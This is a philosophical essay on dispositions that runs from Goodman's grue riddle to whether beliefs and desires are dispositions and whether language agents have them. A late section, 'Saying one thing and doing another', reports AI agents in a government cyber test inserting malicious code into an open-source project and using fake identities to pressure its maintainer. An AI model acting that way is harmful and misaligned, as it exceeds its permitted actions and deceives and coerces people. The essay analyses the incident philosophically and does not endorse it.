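In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), Nelson Goodman argued that the problem of dispositions is part of the problem of induction, which asks what justifies conclusions about unobserved cases. In one of his examples, people can see which things bend when pressed, and the word "flexible" extends that classification to things that nobody is pressing. Goodman called this "projecting" a predicate from known cases to others. Predicting the future from the past is another example.

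Goodman then showed that the known cases do not determine which predicate to project to unexamined cases. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future time T and is green, or if it is not examined before T and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds not examined before T are blue.

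The same construction works for fragility. A thing is "frurdy" if it is struck before 2050 and is fragile, or is not struck before 2050 and is sturdy. If every glass struck so far was fragile, every one was also frurdy. Someone who infers that all glasses are frurdy will conclude that a glass not struck before 2050 is safe to drop.

Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "frurdy" doesn't by itself justify rejecting it. Suppose "sturgile" means the reverse of "frurdy", so that it applies to sturdy things that someone strikes before 2050 and fragile things that nobody strikes by then. Anyone who grew up with these two words would have to mention the date to define "fragile", as "frurdy if someone strikes it before 2050, and sturgile otherwise".

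Dispositions also allow a harder version of the grue riddle. People can test "all emeralds are green" against "all emeralds are grue" by waiting until T and looking at some new emeralds. But suppose a thing is "frurdy" if it is fragile and someone strikes it at some time, or if it is sturdy and nobody ever does. "All glasses are fragile" and "all glasses are frurdy" then disagree only about glasses that nobody ever strikes, so striking a glass cannot show which hypothesis is true.

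Choosing the glasses at random helps a little. Suppose someone draws ten of the 20 glasses in a cupboard this way and strikes them, and all ten break. If only ten of the 20 had been fragile, the chance of drawing exactly those ten would have been 1 in 184,756. However, this calculation assumes that the draw had no connection with which glasses were fragile. That assumption is based on past experience of glasses and random draws, so the inference still relies on induction.

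### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue". A predicate is well entrenched if people have often projected it, or another predicate that is true of the same things. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence, Goodman thought people should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicates. People have projected "fragile" for centuries but have never projected "frurdy". A new scientific word has not been projected before, but Goodman allowed it to inherit some entrenchment from related words.

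This gives the right answer about glasses, but it is unclear why the history of a word should be evidence about the glasses themselves. If a community had always called its glasses "frurdy" when packing and insuring them, then under Goodman's rule its members could reasonably expect unstruck glasses to be sturdy in 2050, although they had seen the same breakages as everyone else. Goodman could accept this because he thought that justifying induction meant describing the rules behind the inferences people accept. Critics wanted a solution to do more than that, and some doubted that the rules worked on their own terms. The 1965 paper *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* used counterexamples to argue that entrenchment does not solve the riddle.

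### Natural kinds

W. V. Quine answered by appealing to natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. In his essay "Natural Kinds", Quine (1969) argued that people expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones would be if only one were green. He held that green emeralds form a kind, and that a predicate is projectible if it is true of all and only the things of a kind.

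Quine explained dispositions in the same way. In *Natural kinds and dispositions*, van Rooij and Schulz (2021) quote his remark that a thing that never gets into water is soluble if it is of the same kind as things that did or will dissolve. For sugar, the relevant kind is sugar itself, not soluble things in general. The distinction matters for fragility because fragile things such as wine glasses and houses of cards have little in common apart from being easy to break. The melting point of one piece of window glass is a good guide to that of another piece, but it is almost useless for predicting the melting point of some other fragile thing.

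Quine admitted that the general idea of similarity had a doubtful place in science. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he suggested that natural selection gave people a sense of similarity that fits nature well enough for simple predictions, and that science later improves on it. His account explains why people project "green", but it does not show that they are right to, because natural selection can favour only what has already worked. Animals that expected emeralds to be grue would have done equally well up to now.

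Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, adds that nobody has a universal account of natural kinds. In practice, scientists identify them from the central terms of their current theories. Even a complete list of kinds would not show how strongly a sample supports a conclusion.

### Why a shared causal basis helps

Norton compares inferring that all bismuth melts at 271°C because some samples do with inferring that all wax melts at 91°C because some samples do. The two inferences have the same form. Chemists accept the conclusion about bismuth after testing a few samples, but the conclusion about wax is unsafe because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. The chemical fact that samples of an element generally have the same physical properties justifies the inference about bismuth, though there are exceptions such as sulphur, which has several forms with different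 melting points.

The brittleness of glass comes mainly from the material, so it varies little from piece to piece, like the melting point of bismuth. Its strength depends on each piece's flaws, so it varies more, like the melting point of wax. One broken window is therefore good evidence that the next window is brittle, but poor evidence of the load that would break it.

Chemists also had to learn by induction that elements are uniform, and this induction needs supporting facts of its own. Norton thinks this is less troubling than the traditional problem, in which a universal rule of induction has to justify itself. But because induction depends on background facts, a person who knew nothing about materials could not learn much from a single broken glass.

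Van Rooij and Schulz propose that a thing is disposed to show a manifestation m in condition C if it belongs to a kind k whose members have a relatively high causal power to show m in C. For example, an untested mushroom is edible because it is a chanterelle and eating chanterelles does not kill people. If anything made of glass has a structure that causes breaking, each breakage is evidence about a structure that untested glasses also have.

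They measure causal power by comparing the kind with its alternatives:

**power = [P(m | k, C) − P(m | other kinds, C)] / [1 − P(m | other kinds, C)]**

Suppose 90% of glass tumblers break when dropped, compared with 20% of tumblers made of other materials. The power is 0.7/0.8, meaning that 87.5% of the non-glass tumblers that survived would have broken if they had been glass. Observations alone justify this reading if being glass never saves a tumbler that would otherwise have broken, and if nothing influences both what a tumbler is made of and whether it breaks.

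The measure works better as a test of whether being glass makes a difference than as a definition of fragility. If the other tumblers also broke 90% of the time, glass would have a power of zero and would not count as disposed to break, although it would break as easily as before.

Kinds with varied members are also a problem. A particular St Bernard can be dangerous even though most are not. For such cases, Van Rooij and Schulz suggest replacing the natural kind with a group of things extremely similar to the one in question. A narrower group is a better guide, but observers will usually have seen fewer of its members.

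### How much one breakage shows

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how much uniformity matters. Suppose a shop receives a large stock of tumblers. A fragile tumbler breaks in 90% of blows and a sturdy one in 1%. The shopkeeper thinks there is a 50% chance that any given tumbler is fragile, then strikes one, and it breaks. If the shopkeeper knows that all the tumblers are alike, the probability that they are fragile becomes:

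**(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 98.9%**

The result is very different if the stock may be mixed.

| What the shopkeeper knows | Chance that the next tumbler is fragile, before the blow | After one tumbler breaks |
|---|---|---|
| All the tumblers are alike | 50% | 98.9% |
| The stock is a mixture, and every proportion of fragile tumblers is equally likely | 50% | 66% |
| Exactly half the tumblers are fragile, in random order | 50% | 50% |

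With the mixture of unknown proportions, the first 90 or so tumblers tested would all have to break before the shopkeeper could be 98.9% sure about the next one. With the half-and-half stock, the breakage is strong evidence about the broken tumbler but practically none about the others.

The shopkeeper can also learn whether the stock is uniform. Suppose they begin 80% sure that all the tumblers are alike, and otherwise expect a mixture of unknown proportions. The first breakage leaves their confidence at 80%, because it was equally likely whether the stock was uniform or mixed. If a second tumbler also breaks, their confidence rises to about 86%.

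Bayes's theorem does not solve Goodman's riddle, however. If all the tumblers are fragile, any tumbler struck today has a 90% chance of breaking, and the same is true if they are all frurdy. A breakage therefore leaves the relative probability of the two hypotheses unchanged. A shopkeeper who thought the first a thousand times more probable before the blow should still think so afterwards. The reason for favouring it has to come from elsewhere, such as the knowledge that cracks spread in the same way whatever the date.

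### When nothing happens

Suppose a manufacturer drops 300 plastic cups and none of them breaks. This doesn't show that the cups never break. If each drop has a probability p of breaking a cup, and the drops are independent, the probability of no breakages in n drops is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

For 300 drops, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 drops without a breakage would happen less than 5% of the time. A caterer whose staff drop 10,000 cups a year could still see about 100 of them break. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 drops without a breakage.

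The drops also have to be independent. If the manufacturer used only ten cups and dropped each one 30 times, a cup that survived its first drop would probably survive the others too. The test would then give only ten independent checks, and the upper bound on the share of defective cups would be about 26%. Time without a stimulus is not a test either, so 300 days in a cupboard provide no evidence about whether a glass would break if dropped.

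Finally, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the manufacturer tested the cups in a warm room, but one drop in ten happens in a cold store where every cup breaks. The overall breakage rate could then be almost 11%. Mellor describes a prefabricated bridge that would break if dropped on the way to the site, but not from the vibration of ordinary traffic. Years of carrying traffic safely would be no evidence that the bridge could survive being dropped.

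### How masks and mimics mislead observers

A mask can hide a disposition even from someone who tests a thing many times. A courier who drops 300 wrapped glasses without a breakage can correctly infer that wrapped glasses rarely break, but would be wrong to infer that the glasses themselves are sturdy. A mimic makes a thing appear to have a disposition it lacks. Diamonds burn at extremely high temperatures, so a person who had only seen them in a furnace might call them flammable.

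The remedy is to change only the suspected interferer. The courier can unwrap some glasses, and the experimenter can take a diamond out of the furnace and hold a match to it. The same method can also show that a supposed cause makes no difference. In an invented example, restaurants with stone floors buy mostly green tumblers, and households with carpets buy mostly clear ones.

| Where the tumbler fell | Green tumblers broken | Clear tumblers broken |
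|---|---|---|
| Stone | 630 of 700 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Carpet | 10 of 100 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| All drops | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

On either floor, green and clear tumblers break equally often. But the totals make green tumblers look much more fragile, with a causal power of 75% on van Rooij and Schulz's measure, because the type of buyer influences both the colour of the tumbler and the floor it lands on. This violates one of the assumptions behind the measure.

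This method works only for interferers that someone thinks of changing, and some interferers are part of the test itself. Van Rooij and Schulz describe a blue deep-sea fish that would turn red if anyone shone a light on it. Divers could change the lamp, the depth and the time of day, and the fish would look red every time. To learn that it is blue in the dark, they would need other evidence, such as a study of its skin pigments. Similarly, Tugby's robot is always safe to touch, so changing its surroundings would not reveal the charged battery inside, but an engineer could find the battery by opening the robot.

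### Can people see that a glass is fragile?

Some philosophers think that people do not always need to infer a disposition, because they can see that a glass is fragile. Vetter suggested in 2015 that this is plausible if perception is rich enough. It fits well with the psychologist James Gibson's theory that people and animals perceive "affordances", or what things allow them to do, such as that a tree can be climbed. Vetter has since moved towards an account of how people know what is possible, starting from their experience as agents.

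*Relational Troubles* (Giannini and Schoonen 2022) criticises a version of the perceptual view on which dispositions are basic powers and a person learns that a glass can break by perceiving what its power is. Many defenders of basic powers also think that a power's identity depends on its relations to other properties, and these relations probably connect all physical properties in one network. E. J. Lowe had already objected that nobody could then know one power without knowing the whole network. Giannini and Schoonen add that it is even less plausible that people learn all this by looking, since nobody can discover Schrödinger's equation, a basic law of quantum physics, by looking at a coffee mug. They argue that the view also fails if perception reveals only part of a power's nature, or if relations determine only part of it.

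This argument does not refute the more modest claim that people can see that a glass is fragile. A waiter might recognise fragility without knowing what it ultimately is, just as a child can recognise water without knowing its chemistry.

A simpler objection is that a clear acrylic tumbler can look exactly like a glass one. Defenders can reply that all perception is fallible, since people can see lemons even though wax lemons sometimes fool them. But someone who had never come across glass would presumably see only a thin, shiny object, so the waiter's ability seems to depend on having learned how such objects behave. It is also reliable only where most tumblers that look like glass are glass, so the waiter would often be wrong at a campsite where most of them are acrylic.

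## Are beliefs and desires dispositions?

A waiter who knows that a glass is fragile carries it carefully, moves it away from the edge of the table and warns a colleague who grabs it. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle held that to have a belief is to be prone to do such things. In one of his examples, a person who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin is prone to tell others so and to object when they deny it, but also to skate warily, to shudder and to imagine accidents. The belief is a multi-track disposition because it shows itself in all these different ways.

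Ryle likened a disposition statement to a ticket, because it entitles people to infer one fact from another. If Maria believes the ice is thin and sees her son walking towards the middle of the pond, we can infer that she will probably call him back. We don't have to find a hidden event in her mind first, just as people could use the word "fragile" before anyone knew about molecules.

### The objection from Chisholm and Geach

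In 1957, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both objected that no particular behaviour follows from a belief alone. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, illustrates Chisholm's point with a man called Geronimo, who believes his aunt will arrive at the station in 25 minutes. Geronimo is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up and has a reasonable idea of the way. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who once stood bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market as a penance. If Johnson had gone early and waited for a shower, he would have been acting on the belief that it was about to rain, but nobody could have recognised this without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

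The objection is a problem for any definition that mentions only behaviour. Suppose that believing it is raining means being disposed to take an umbrella when going out. This fails for someone who likes getting wet, so the stimulus condition has to include wanting to stay dry. It also has to include believing that umbrellas keep rain off, and that the object by the door is an umbrella. But wanting to stay dry is, in part, being disposed to take an umbrella when one believes that it is raining, so the definitions of the belief and the desire each mention the other.

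Definitions of fragility also risk circularity, but only when philosophers try to list the exceptions. They can describe the ordinary case, in which a glass breaks when struck, without using the word "fragile". Belief has no ordinary case of this kind, because people who believe it is raining act differently depending on what they want.

The objection shows that talk about beliefs can't be replaced with talk about behaviour. Beliefs could still be dispositions, because the conditions for one disposition can include other dispositions. For example, salt's solubility in water is a disposition, even though salt dissolves only because water is disposed to dissolve it.

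### Defining belief and desire together

One reply is to define the two states as a pair. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote a version that Robert Stalnaker published in 1984. In simpler words:

- Desiring P means being disposed to do things that would help to bring P about if one's beliefs were correct.
- Believing P means being disposed to do things that would help one to get what one wants if P and one's other beliefs were correct.

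An observer can't apply either definition alone. The observer has to consider everything a person is disposed to do and ask which combination of beliefs and desires would make sense of it.

More than one combination may fit. Suppose people take an umbrella whenever

**p × b > c**

where p is how likely they think rain is, b is how much they would mind getting wet, and c is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and would mind getting wet ten times as much as carrying the umbrella. Ben thinks there is an 80% chance and would mind only 2.5 times as much. In both cases p × b is twice c, so both take the umbrella. If it became three times as much of a nuisance, both would leave it at home. Watching them with umbrellas will never separate Alice's beliefs from Ben's.

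A bet can tell them apart. If it wins two points when it rains and loses one when it doesn't, Ben should accept it and Alice should decline, assuming both simply want points. In an essay written in 1926, Frank Ramsey showed how to work out a person's degrees of belief and strengths of desire from their choices between such gambles. His method assumes that the person chooses consistently, which people often don't.

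Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, build a similar assumption into their theory. On their view, a thing has certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as the rational behaviour of something with those beliefs and desires. This condition could be too easy to meet. A thermostat's behaviour, for example, makes sense if it wants the room to be at 20°C and believes that the room is colder. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett responds to such cases by saying that an interpretation counts only if it explains the thing better than a purely physical or engineering description would.

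### Adding thoughts and feelings

Schwitzgebel replies to Chisholm by giving up on defining mental states in non-mental terms. He asks only when it is correct to say that a person believes something, so his answer can refer to other beliefs and desires.

On his account, each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with it. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes behaviour, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer; conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer there; and what he calls cognitive dispositions, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having the belief. The more of them a person has, and the more central those are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that they have the belief.

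The felt and cognitive dispositions let a theory attribute beliefs and desires to creatures whose behaviour doesn't show them. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but cannot act on them. A theory based on behaviour alone implies that they have no such beliefs. Schwitzgebel can say that they do, because they still draw conclusions and feel surprise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the cognitive dispositions alone might be enough. They add that if advanced aliens made contact, people could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs before knowing whether they were conscious.

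Schwitzgebel also has to deal with exceptions. Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and doesn't offer any to a thirsty guest. His silence doesn't count against the belief. Neither would it if he kept silent because a bomb would explode if he spoke. Schwitzgebel calls such failures excused, and they work much like masks. A failure is usually excused if it is confined to a narrow range of situations, so that Joe would behave as expected once the guest left. If Joe knew that his fridge was full of Budweiser but didn't know that Budweiser is beer, the excuse would be weaker, because the mistake would affect much more of what he says and does.

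Schwitzgebel admits that this test mostly restates what people mean by "other things being equal". He doubts that anyone could list all the excuses, but points out that scientists use generalisations with unlisted exceptions all the time.

### People who half believe something

Schwitzgebel claims that the main advantage of his account is how it treats people who match only part of a stereotype. Ellen studied Spanish for four years and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet when she speaks Spanish, she correctly treats words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man. It is fair to say that she believes the rule if someone wants to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but not if they want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Madrid.

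Geraldine's case is harder. Her teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies this over lunch with a friend, but she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes.

Neither woman is simply unsure. A person who is 60% confident of something hesitates over it in most situations, but Geraldine is confident of one thing at lunch and of the opposite at two in the morning. Schwitzgebel thinks that once someone has described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she "really" believes.

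Representationalists instead hold that to believe something is to have a mental representation with that content that plays the right causal role in one's thinking. Moore (2023) reports in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel calls his own account superficial because it identifies belief with a pattern of surface phenomena, and calls representationalism deep because it identifies belief with a feature that causes the pattern. The dispute resembles the one about whether fragility is the glass's molecular structure or a further property that the structure gives it.

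A representationalist can say that Geraldine has stored both "he smokes" and "he does not smoke", and that different situations activate different ones. This might explain her behaviour better than a list of her dispositions, which does not explain why they divide as they do. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that representationalists assume too much about how the mind is built, including which representations cause behaviour. His objection is strong while nobody can identify such representations in a brain, but weaker for an AI system whose internal states researchers can inspect.

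### Conflicting desires

Desires conflict more often than beliefs do, and a person can have conflicting desires without being confused. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and dispositions*, gives the example of someone who wants coffee because they love the taste but also wants to refrain so that they can sleep. On a common view, a person's mental states determine what they are disposed to do only when taken all together, so someone who would refuse the coffee has just one relevant disposition, to refuse it.

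Ashwell argues that a person who wants both coffee and sleep has two dispositions, one to drink the coffee and one to refuse it, which conflict just as the desires do. If the desire for sleep wins, it masks the disposition to drink. She develops this view in *Conflicts of Desire*, where she appeals to the experience of feeling torn between two things. On the common view, it is hard to say what the losing desire contributes to the person's dispositions.

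Removing a mask can provide evidence that the disposition was there. If a waiter offers decaffeinated coffee and the person accepts at once, they presumably desired the taste all along. But a critic could say that the person was only ever disposed to drink coffee *that would not keep them awake*, just as Choi says a packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing.

Because both desires belong to the same person, Ashwell's view requires intrinsic masks. In *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), she argues that anyone who accepts masks should accept intrinsic ones. Her example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow it whole without harm, but peeling it would only expose the poison already inside.

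In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird reject a similar use of masks. They discuss the theory that a person who makes mistakes in arithmetic still has a disposition to follow the rule for addition, but that the person's other dispositions mask it. They reply that at least some of these other dispositions are intrinsic and relatively permanent, so the person does not have a straightforward disposition to follow the rule.

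This is less of a problem for the coffee drinker, whose wish to sleep will be gone by morning, than for a man who has always wanted to climb mountains but has a lifelong terror of heights. He will never climb one, so no change in his usual behaviour will reveal the desire. Schwitzgebel's felt dispositions would help, because the man may envy climbers and daydream about summits.

### Do language agents have beliefs and desires?

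Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, which are programs that combine a large language model with files of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent begins with a written backstory. The program records what the agent observes, and the language model picks out important memories, draws general conclusions from them and then writes a plan for the day. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers to plan the party.

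Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidates for the agent's beliefs and desires are sentences in its memory file, with desires taking the form "You desire that P". A dispositionalist would say that the sentence is more accurately the causal basis of the belief. If an agent's file contained "the café is closed" but the agent kept planning to have lunch there, a dispositionalist would have little reason to say that it believed the café was closed.

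The table gives their conclusions for agents with no conscious experience.

| Theory | Does a language agent have beliefs and desires? |
|---|---|
| Dispositions to behave and think, as in Stalnaker's definitions | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Yes |
| Representationalism, in Jerry Fodor's version | Yes |
| Schwitzgebel's account of belief | It is a borderline case of a believer |
| Desire as a disposition to feel pleasure | It has no desires |

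These conclusions matter for ethics because, on a popular theory of wellbeing, someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. If the party planner has desires, a successful party would be good *for the agent*, whether or not it feels anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that people should take seriously the possibility that language agents have wellbeing, since several leading theories imply it, but they don't claim to have proved it.

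The step from disposition to wellbeing is the most doubtful part of the argument. Warren Quinn imagined a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw, although he found nothing attractive about having it on. Turning on more radios would not make his life better. Chris Heathwood concluded that wellbeing depends on genuine attraction and not on mere dispositions to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction could depend on how the disposition arises. The party planner reasons from its goals to its actions, whereas Quinn's urge does not come from reasoning. But a person could reason about how to reach the most radios and still find nothing appealing about turning them on.

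In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein separate whether language models represent the world from whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained a second program to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The second program was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games, the model played just as well after that opening, so it had not simply memorised games.

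Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action less conclusive. Coding agents break a large task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails, and this behaviour is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. However, the user supplies the goal, and many agents start each session without memories of earlier ones. They think the most serious difficulty is that small changes in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour.

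They consider two replies. The first is that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a chess player in one conversation and a poet in another need not agree. The second is that a model might always have the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things because it is not always sincere. The second reply is hard to test because, as in the umbrella problem, an observer who can freely adjust the supposed goal can explain almost any inconsistency.

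### Predicting answers from a degree of belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) reduce this freedom by telling the model what is at stake. They tested nine language models on three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For each kind, they used 500 cases and asked 16 separate questions about every case.

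Three of the questions asked how likely the event was. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these specified what was at stake, either as a probability threshold, as the costs of different mistakes or as a bet. For example, a bet might win four points if the patient has the disease and lose one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the expected gain is

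**4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1**

so a model that simply maximises points should accept whenever p is above 20%. An instruction to screen patients with at least a 20% chance of disease should lead to the same choices.

Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one number per case, z, could account for all 16 answers. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. For a decision, their formula was:

**log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β × log[z / (1 − z)]**

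P is the probability that the model answers yes. The values of α and β are fitted for each question, and β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes yes more likely. When β is large, the model switches sharply from no to yes at a particular degree of belief. If the switch is at 20%, a model with β = 4 answers yes about 4% of the time when z is 10%, and about 90% of the time when z is 30%. With β = 1, the figures are 31% and 63%, so the degree of belief predicts the decision much less well.

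To test the idea, they estimated z from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve them. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

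Smolin and Wilder also fitted the formula without one way of describing the stakes, or without one of the three subjects, and its predictions for the best models remained accurate. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to accept an equivalent decision described another way. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

These results are good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting what capable models do in such tasks. They are weaker evidence about desires, because most of the questions specified the stakes. They also cover only a small part of Schwitzgebel's stereotype. A simple calculator that estimated each patient's risk and applied the stated threshold would pass the kidney disease test perfectly, and few people would say that it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results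 and still deny that the models have beliefs.

They also asked what holds the belief. For two of the models, they sampled several passages of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability after each. About half the variation in the answers depended on which passage came before. A degree of belief therefore belongs partly to the trained model and partly to the conversation, which somewhat supports the idea that each conversation involves a separate agent.

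### The gaming problem

Language models learn from human writing, so they may produce the outward signs of a mental state without having it. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. They raised it about sentience, but it also applies to belief and desire.

Behavior is weaker evidence of a mental state when it can be explained by imitation. For the shopkeeper, a broken tumbler was strong evidence of fragility because sturdy tumblers rarely break. But suppose a language model would show some sign of fear 90% of the time whether or not it was afraid, because people often describe that sign in the texts the model learned from. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was afraid should still think so after seeing the sign.

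This makes training on human text look like a mimic, like the Hater who tears up the styrofoam dish. For a pure dispositionalist, however, the comparison holds only if the model has just some of the dispositions that make up a belief. An actor playing a frightened man trembles on stage but feels no urge to leave the theatre, so his other dispositions show that he is not afraid. Something that had *all* the dispositions that make up a belief, including untested ones, would have the belief and not be faking it. The gaming problem then becomes a problem about evidence, and the remedy is to test dispositions that a model could not easily have copied. Smolin and Wilder's test does this to some extent, since a model cannot copy a consistent set of bets about an unfamiliar patient from a book.

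This reply faces a problem with an imaginary machine that Ned Block described in 1981. The machine stores a sensible response to everything anyone could say in a conversation of a fixed length. Its verbal dispositions would match those of an intelligent person, but it would only be looking up answers. A dispositionalist must either accept that the machine has beliefs or require the dispositions to have the right kind of cause, which is a step towards representationalism. The Othello results suggest that language models do not work like Block's machine, but this evidence comes from examining what the model has learned as well as its outputs.

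The reply is also unavailable to anyone who, like Schwitzgebel, includes conscious experiences in the profile. On that view, a model could match every behavioural and cognitive part of the stereotype and still lack the experiences. Its descriptions of feeling surprised or disappointed would be weak evidence that it has them, because it learned from people's writing, which is full of such descriptions.

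### Saying one thing and doing another

An AI system could also have a mixed profile because it calls an act harmful but performs it anyway. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The model behind one of these agents would have such a profile if it called these acts harmful when asked about them separately.

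The model may still have believed that the act was harmful. Chisholm and Geach's point implies that such a belief leads someone to avoid an act only if they want to avoid harm more than they want what the act would achieve. Burglars, for example, can know that burglary is harmful and still commit it. The model may have lacked a strong enough desire to avoid harm or, on Ashwell's view, its disposition to finish the task may have masked a disposition to avoid harm.

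The model could instead be more like Geraldine, with one set of dispositions when someone asks a question and another when it is in the middle of a task. One way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether the supposed belief affects anything else the model does during the task. If the model has the belief, it might look for a less harmful method that would work equally well, just as a burglar who knows that burglary is harmful might choose an empty house.

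The consistency Smolin and Wilder found does not settle the matter, because the decisions in their study were also answers to questions. As with Ellen's Spanish, the better description depends on what people need to predict. The model's answers would be a reasonable guide to what else it might say about ethics, but someone deciding whether to let it work unsupervised should give more weight to what it did.

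## Does learning make a disposition different in kind?

People and language models learn many of their dispositions, while a glass is fragile without learning to be. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin thinks learning makes no deep difference. In a 2004 passage that Kasirzadeh and McGeer quote, she describes the ability to choose for reasons as a bundle of dispositions that are more complex than fragility or solubility but do not differ from them "in kind".

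Vihvelin aims to defend free will against determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. A sugar lump is soluble even if the past and the laws guaranteed that it would stay dry. If the ability to stand up is a disposition of the same sort, a person could have it even if the past and the laws guaranteed that they would stay seated.

Ryle, who treated beliefs as dispositions, thought intelligence consisted of dispositions too. But he denied that they were like a glass's.

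### Objects, habits and skills

Victoria McGeer developed Ryle's view in *Intelligent Capacities* (2018), and she and Kasirzadeh later applied it to AI. On her account, an object has its dispositions without practice, simply because its structure is fairly stable. A manufacturer can toughen a pane of glass, whereas a child learning to ride a bicycle improves through her own efforts, by trying to ride, noticing what goes wrong and adjusting.

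Practice produces both habits and skills. Habits, such as tying shoelaces or a dog's sitting on command, involve much the same behaviour each time and fade without repetition. Skills, such as mountaineering or arguing a case, also fade without use, but using a skill revises it, so that, in Ryle's words, "one performance is modified by its predecessors". He thought that drill, which makes a pupil repeat a response, was enough for a habit, but that a skill required training, in which criticism and example develop the pupil's own judgement.

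A good driver can cope with unfamiliar cars, ice and a country where people drive on the other side of the road. It is hard to believe that the driver's brain already contains a suitable response to every such situation. Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that it doesn't have to, because the driver adjusts along the way, so the robustness of the skill is spread out over time.

Vihvelin could accept all of this and add that a readiness to adjust is just one more disposition. Some objects also change with use: copper wire hardens as it is bent, and a balloon is easier to blow up the second time. But a learner, unlike the wire or the balloon, changes in ways that depend on whether an attempt succeeded, and this seems a better mark of learning than change through use alone.

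Learning may not mark a sharp boundary between habits and skills. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think the difference is probably one of degree, and Huffermann argues in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake* that habits are themselves intelligent and lie on a continuum with skills.

### The duplicate who has never practised

Suppose a freak accident produces an exact duplicate of a concert pianist. The duplicate has never touched a piano, but if abilities depend on a person's present physical state, it can play as well as the original.

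Vihvelin accepts this result for what she calls narrow abilities. Clarke explains in *Free Will and Abilities to Act* that someone has the narrow ability to play the piano if they have the necessary skill and the physical and psychological capacity to use it. A wide ability also requires suitable surroundings, such as a piano that isn't locked away. Vihvelin holds that exact duplicates under the same laws have the same narrow abilities, which is Lewis's principle about dispositions applied to people.

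Kasirzadeh and McGeer grant that the duplicate would have the pianist's abilities, but think the example is misleading. The brain networks behind human abilities need regular activity to survive, so the duplicate would have to start practising or its playing would get worse.

This is true, but it concerns how long the ability lasts, not whether the duplicate has it today. An ice sculpture keeps its shape only in a freezer, yet its shape is the same kind of property as a marble statue's. Practice seems to be a cause of human abilities, not part of what they are. Abilities that involve particular thoughts may be exceptions. Clarke notes that, on some theories, what a person can think about depends partly on their history, so the duplicate might be unable to think about the pianist's old teacher, whom it has never met.

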